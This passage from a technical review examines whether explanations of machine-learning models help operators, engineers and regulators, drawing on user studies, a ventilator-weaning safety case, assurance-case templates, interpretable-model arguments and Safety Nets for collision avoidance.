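Explanations have reduced over-reliance on AI when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem. In a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, an AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw an explanation, such as the path highlighted in the maze. The explanation made little difference in easy mazes, because people could find the way themselves. In hard mazes, tracing a highlighted path and noticing that it crossed a wall was much quicker than searching for the exit, and people followed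 wrong advice less often.

An attribution rarely gives people something they can check. Suppose a collision avoidance network advises a strong right turn and the display shows that the angle to the intruder contributed 60% of the score. The pilot has nothing to compare that number with. If the display instead shows that an aircraft is two miles away on the left, the pilot can check this against the traffic display or by looking out of the window. This message contains less information about the network, but it can help the pilot catch a false detection.

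Longer explanations can also slow people down and leave them less satisfied, as they did in a study with 100 participants cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a plain warning that an apartment was unusual helped people somewhat in correcting the model's estimate. Such a warning directs attention to the inputs on which the model is likely to fail, without explaining the model.

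### Learning in advance where the system is weak

Operators can also learn such patterns before they start work. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to produce the lessons automatically:

1. Record how people decide without the AI, and when they rely on it without any training.
2. Search for groups of similar inputs on which people would do better if they relied on the AI more, or less.
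3. Have a language model describe each group in words, and refine the description with examples from inside and outside the group.
4. Teach people the descriptions, each with the advice to use or ignore the AI.

The training raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2%, compared with no training, when they had to detect traffic lights in noisy images taken from a car. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. People who saw only a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on each question, without the training, did worse. The training may have helped only with the images because people can recognise a dark or blurred scene at a glance, but find it harder to see that a question belongs to a kind the AI gets wrong.

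People need help finding these groups. In earlier work by the same team, participants had to describe for themselves where an artificial AI model was weak or strong. Only half did so correctly, and they made significantly better decisions than the rest.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends that descriptions of an AI's behavior tell people when and how to override it, be short enough to remember, and cover only common or serious failures. In experiments on detecting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds, such descriptions could help people identify the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a replay of each conflict and the program's choices for instructors and trainees to study, but describes that much detail as an unnecessary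 burden in routine operations.

Few studies directly compare explanations of different scope. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments on loans and job applications, with 242 participants. People saw either SHAP-style attributions for the case or "model-centric" explanations. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with attributions as with model-centric explanations. When the AI was wrong and unsure, attributions seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who do not especially enjoy analytical thinking and increase it among those who do.

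That last finding rests on only 133 decisions. The paper's text gives copying rates between 11% and 28%, but the coefficients in its regression table imply rates of 62% to 81% for the hiring task. The loan experiment used rules from Anchors as its model-centric explanations, although each rule covers only the region around one input. Participants saw both kinds of explanation while making decisions, so the study does not compare an explanation during the task with training beforehand.

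*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment with a recommendation system in which local and global explanations together worked better than either alone. The experiments on traffic lights and on mazes suggest a similar combination for operators. A driver would learn in training that the system often misses traffic lights in rain, and on the road a box around the detected light would let her check it. None of these studies tested that combination on a safety task.

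### Engineers and planted faults

Designers look for faults in the network rather than errors in one piece of advice. Researchers can test them by planting a fault and asking whether they find it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in this way, with a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them:

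| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a clear success, although the same students answered twice and there was no separate control group. The fault was also easy to see and name once LIME had highlighted it.

Other planted faults were harder to find. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were fit for sale. Some classifiers had faults such as wrong training labels or a reliance on backgrounds. Participants failed to identify the defective classifiers from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right. They would probably have approved a classifier that was right for bad reasons, which is when an engineer most needs an explanation.

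Experience with the tools is not enough to prevent this. Kaur and colleagues, also in 2020, planted problems such as missing values and duplicate features in a dataset, then gave it to data scientists along with either SHAP or a model that displays its own feature effects. Many trusted the output too readily, and few could accurately explain the charts. Some used the charts to justify odd results instead of investigating them.

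Explanations also help less when engineers don't know what they are looking for. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested networks that relied on an artificial cue unknown to the person using the explanation. Attributions and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially for cues such as a slight blur, which has no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. Attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on a cue that the network ignored, which could lead an engineer to waste time correcting a fault that does not exist.

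## What can explanations contribute to a safety case?

A safety case divides one large claim about a system into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. The argument states why the large claim follows from the smaller ones. Suppose a company wants to show that a car with the toy brake controller will stop before it reaches any obstacle on a dry test track, at up to 30 km/h:

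| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whenever an obstacle is within 20 metres, the two sensor readings add up to at least 0.5 | Sensor trials |
| The network brakes whenever the readings add up to at least 0.5 | A verifier's proof |
| The car stops within 15 metres of the network's signal | Braking tests |

If all three claims are true, the car stops with at least five metres to spare, but any two alone don't guarantee this. Even an accurate attribution for a single braking decision would support none of the claims, while a proved rule for the whole network supports the claim about the network. Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims, circles for evidence and diamonds for parts that still need work.

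### Matching explanations to claims

Most learned controllers are too complex for a complete rule, but explanations can still support narrower claims:

| Claim | Explanations that help | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the operating domain | Typical and influential training examples, clusters of inputs | A count of the data against a list of operating conditions |
| The network uses the intended cues | Attributions averaged or clustered over many inputs | Tests that change only the cue |
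| Known failures have a bounded cause | Clusters of failures, turned into conditions | Failure rates inside and outside those conditions |
| The operator can intervene in time | A per-input explanation that is quick to check, and training on weak spots | Trials in which some of the advice is wrong |
| Investigators can reconstruct an accident | Per-input explanations of the recorded decisions | Recorded inputs and a copy of the same network |

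Explanations are better at refuting the claim about cues than at supporting it. One confirmed case of a network relying on copyright text is enough to refute it, but a set of sensible heatmaps is weak support unless the heatmaps would probably have exposed a bad cue. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a network relies on an unintended cue, and they inspect its heatmaps and find nothing. If such an inspection exposes 60% of bad cues and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to

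(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9%.

If it exposes only 10% of them, the chance falls to 18%. A safety case that relies on heatmaps should therefore estimate this detection rate, for example by using networks with planted faults.

An explanation of a known failure has to lead to a restriction on when the network's output is used. If a gaze detector fails when the head angle exceeds 210 degrees, the developer can have the car ignore its output above that angle. The safety case then has to show that the car can measure the angle reliably and that the detector's failure rate below 210 degrees is acceptable. If an explanation only groups failed images together and does not identify such a condition, the developer cannot specify when the car should ignore the output.

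The claim about operators has the least support from explanations so far, because trials have rarely shown that explanations help people reject wrong advice.

### Weaning patients from a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) builds part of a safety case around a real dataset. Patients who cannot breathe unaided may need a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long causes needless discomfort and prolongs the risk of pneumonia. The researchers trained a convolutional network on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive care records, to predict from 25 features whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed in the next hour. The safety requirement was that this prediction be timely.

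They first compared six kinds of model by area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks two random patients, one from each class, in the right order. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
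| Random forest | 0.748 |

Jia and colleagues chose the convolutional network for its performance and used explanation methods to make up for its opacity.

They then had to decide whether the training data should include patients who needed the tube again within 48 hours. Doctors may have removed the tube too early in these cases, and the network could learn to repeat that mistake. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and overall accuracy hardly differed. They then picked one patient at random from the test patients on whom the two networks disagreed. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator, and only the network trained without the failed removals predicted that.

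To find out which training patients had misled the other network, they used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test patient would change if a training patient z counted slightly more:

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss for one patient with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means z made the prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had failed removals, and among the most influential patients with failed removals, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore excluded all patients with failed removals from the training data.

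This is weak evidence for excluding a whole group. A test patient on whom the other network was right might have supported the opposite conclusion. Doctors will also meet patients whose tube would have to go back in, and the chosen network was trained without any. An engineer could instead keep these patients in the training data and label them as not yet ready.

Jia and colleagues calculated DeepLIFT attributions and averaged them over the dataset to check whether the network relied on sensible factors. The five most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians found the ranking plausible, and it was consistent with a published checklist for weaning.

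The ranking would have exposed a network that relied mainly on, say, the type of admission. But it does not show whether the network treats heavy sedation as a reason to wait or to go ahead. An average can also hide a small group of patients for whom age matters a great deal. The reference input was a made-up patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature, a combination no real patient is likely to have.

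Finally, Jia and colleagues tested robustness with DiCE, a program that generates several counterfactuals for one input. The network's output for a 78-year-old woman was 0.93, and any output above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. DiCE generated three changed versions of her record, with outputs of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. In all three, she had passed a trial of breathing on her own, and the pressure the ventilator maintains between breaths had dropped from 10 to 5. Each version differed from the original in at least five features, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign of robustness for this patient.

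However, the three counterfactuals show only that changing five features can flip the decision. Robustness requires that no smaller change can flip it. A verifier can sometimes prove this, but a search that returns three examples cannot. A doctor could also misread the result as medical advice. Turning the pressure down to 5 may change the network's output without making the patient more ready to breathe alone.

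The explanations enter the argument at three points:

| Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Data management is sound | None in this paper | Undeveloped |
| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | AUC comparison, available explanation methods | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Needs more, such as reasons for the training settings |
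| The software is correct | None in this paper | Undeveloped |
| The network performs well | AUC | Supported |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs more patients |
| The network relies on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT, medical literature, clinicians' review | Supported |

Jia and colleagues call this a partial argument and say it does not justify using the network on patients, which will often require clinical trials. They see no role for explanation methods in showing that the software is correct, since ordinary software engineering does that. They also point out that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and that clinicians still have to judge whether the model's behaviour is justified. The safety requirement also needs more direct evidence. An AUC does not distinguish a prediction that comes an hour too early from one that comes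 two days too early, so it is a poor measure of whether predictions are timely.

### A reusable argument for interpretability

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a template for the part of a safety case that concerns explanations. The template's main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer fills in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context, then argues that the method, context and format of the explanations are right.

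They demonstrate the template on a system that the AI company DeepMind built to diagnose eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral.

| Part of the argument | What the developer must show | Eye disease system |
|---|---|---|
| Method | It explains the right thing, and faithfully | The system works in two steps, as clinicians do, and displays the tissue map |
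| Time | The explanation comes when people need it | With every diagnosis |
| Setting | People can get at it where they work | In the clinic |
| Audience | It serves the people who need it | Retinal specialists |
| Format | They can understand it | A tissue map, which they already use |

Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition because the system really does work in these two steps. The explanation describes the steps accurately, but both networks remain opaque. A specialist can compare the tissue map with the scan and notice a missing lesion, but cannot follow how the second network gets from a correct map to a wrong referral. The claim about the audience also needs evidence that specialists catch more errors with the map, and the example includes none.

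The template is useful mainly as a checklist. A developer who fills it in for a collision avoidance display would discover early that a heatmap is the wrong format for a pilot with seconds to act. Ward and Habli recommend issuing the safety case in successive versions, from data collection to operation, so that developers can still change the data or the model when an explanation reveals a weakness. But the template does not connect interpretability to particular hazards, so a system can be sufficiently interpretable and still be unsafe. Ward and Habli leave this gap to future work.

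The hardest requirement to meet is that the method be faithful. In their 2021 white paper, Delseny and colleagues noted a lack of methods for showing that an explanation is correct. Verifiers could already prove some explanations of small networks correct by then, and researchers have since extended such proofs to much larger networks, though mainly with small images. There has been no similar advance for attributions, so engineers still have to check each one by changing the input. A developer who fills in the template today can offer proofs for some explanations of modest networks and test results for the rest.

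### Data and test results as an explanation

Cima and colleagues argue that regulators can get a system-level explanation of a network without using any explanation method. Domain experts, such as pilots, can review the training data, which people have to label anyway. Machine learning specialists can check the training process and the mathematical bounds on the error rate for new inputs. They consider this a better explanation than anyone can give of a pilot's complex decisions, since nobody has a global account of how a human brain makes them.

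This kind of explanation gives a reason to expect a certain error rate, but does not identify what the network responds to. The two horse classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied had almost the same precision on the same photographs, but only one relied on copyright text. Their statistical explanations would have been almost identical. Cima and colleagues would treat this as a fault in the data, because their guarantee assumes that the data represent the operating domain. Photographs do not represent it if one kind of object often comes with a copyright line. Cima and colleagues give the well-known story of a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day. A developer would have found the problem before training by checking whether photographs with and without tanks were spread evenly over the day.

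But a developer can only check conditions that somebody has thought to list. Cima and colleagues therefore use explanation methods in the step of their development process where engineers independently verify the data and the training. The engineers start by suspecting that the network uses its data in a way that does not fit the operating domain, and collect evidence until they can reject that suspicion. Cima and colleagues warn that applying the methods without clear requirements can produce false confidence.

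As Christensen and colleagues point out, EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the theoretical limits on error are often too loose to be useful for large networks, unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. In practice, the system-level explanation then depends mostly on test results.

Explanation methods can add to these results by helping engineers find the likely cause of an error, such as the aircraft detector mistaking a traffic cone for a helicopter. Cima and colleagues distinguish spurious errors, which occur at random, from systematic ones, which recur whenever the cause is present. This error was systematic because the network consistently mistook cones for helicopters. Engineers can look for such patterns by retrieving other images that produce similar activity inside the network. If many of these images show cones or R66 helicopters, the shape they share is a likely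 cause.

The distinction can change a safety calculation by many orders of magnitude. The detector examines one video frame after another, and a tracking program combines the results. Suppose the detector misses an aircraft in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in ten frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the misses come from one cause that lasts for all ten frames, such as an unusual paint scheme, the probability can be as high as 5%. A test that measures only the error rate per frame cannot distinguish these cases.

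For a system that advises a pilot, missed aircraft are more dangerous than false alarms. Cima and colleagues classify an unannounced loss of such a system as hazardous if another aircraft poses a threat. They classify false alerts near the ground during take-off or landing as major, which is one level lower. On an autonomous aircraft, both kinds of error can be catastrophic, since a false detection could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground. Missed aircraft are also harder to explain. An enlarged picture of the detected aircraft is enough to confirm a detection, but when the network detects nothing, no such picture can show that it was right. Cima and colleagues suggest displaying where the network's confidence was highest, even if it stayed below the threshold for an alert.

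### Using an interpretable model from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high. As Jia and colleagues summarize her argument, such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. She recommends models that people can understand directly. A safety case for such a model would not need to show that an explanation is faithful, because the model would be its own explanation.

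Rudin also criticises saliency maps for showing only which parts of an image a network uses. Cima and colleagues reproduce her example, a photograph of a husky with one map for the answer "husky" and another for "flute". Both maps highlight much the same parts of the dog, so they do not explain why "husky" is right and "flute" is wrong.

The usual reply is that interpretable models do not perform well enough, especially on images. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of values, and none of them means much alone, so the few values that a short list of rules can use carry little information. Cima and colleagues set aside models that are transparent by design because they assume, without testing it, that such models could not detect aircraft well enough. This is plausible for a distant aircraft against a cluttered background, but a regulator could reasonably ask them to test such a model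 against theirs.

For data in tables, the case for opaque models depends on the application. In the ventilator study, the convolutional network ordered pairs of patients correctly 92% of the time and logistic regression 83%, which is a large difference if it holds up. But the ordinary neural network did worse than logistic regression. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, did worse than a single tree. This is unusual and suggests that more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. Jia and colleagues partly agree with Rudin, in that they would prefer an interpretable model wherever it performs about as well as an opaque one.

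Some designs fall between these positions. Rudin's group has developed prototype networks, which are partly open to inspection, and the eye disease system makes its intermediate result visible. An aircraft detector with a similar design could first mark the rotor, tail and wings and then decide what the object is. An engineer might then notice, without a saliency map, that the network had marked a traffic cone as a rotor mast.

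### Assurance without explanation

If engineers know the right output for every input that matters, they can check the network on all of them without needing to explain it. Christensen and colleagues do this with Safety Nets, which combine a network with stored corrections for every grid point where the network is wrong. They built one for each of two simplified collision avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. In flight, the system would find the grid point closest to the current situation and use the stored correction if there is one, or the network's advisory if not.

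| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems would fit into the 512 MB of a recent flight computer. Christensen and colleagues measured the times on a desktop workstation, but collision avoidance needs only about one advisory per second, so a much slower processor would be fast enough. A poor network makes the system bigger but not less correct, because the table grows to cover every error. This removes the uncertainty of a statistical limit, and Christensen and colleagues argue that the approach meets or partly meets eleven of EASA's objectives for training and implementation.

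The guarantee applies only at the grid points. In the grid for turns, the next distance after 40,000 feet is 48,000 feet, and the angles are 9 degrees apart. An intruder at 43,000 feet therefore gets the advisory for 40,000, whereas the original system would interpolate between the scores at both distances. An earlier version by other researchers proved agreement with the table over whole boxes of the input space, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time until vertical separation is lost.

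Size is another limit, because the simplified systems leave out much of the real one. The system for turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network instead of 53,792. If the network still erred on 0.35% of them, it would need 4.2 million corrections. At the present 210 bytes each, the corrections for just one of the 40 networks would take up about 880 MB, more than the flight computer's entire memory. A more compact format they propose would need about 13 bytes per correction, or 55 MB per network, which is still over 2 GB for all 40.

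The main limitation of a Safety Net is that it requires a complete table of correct answers. ACAS X has one, but nobody can list the correct response to every possible camera image, so the method does not work for a network that detects aircraft or pedestrians. Even for ACAS X, "correct" means only that the advisory agrees with the table, so engineers need separate evidence that the table's advice is safe.

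None of the eleven objectives concerns explainability. A pilot who receives a strong right advisory from a Safety Net can rely on it to match the table, but still does not know which aircraft prompted it. The most compact design also makes some explanations harder, because its networks are trained to output only the winning advisory. Christensen and colleagues got far fewer errors this way, particularly with small networks, where it often cut the number of corrections by a factor of ten or more. But these networks no longer estimate the scores of the other advisories, so a display could not use them to show how much better a right turn was than a left one. After an accident, an investigator could recover those scores by looking up the recorded situation in the original table on the ground.
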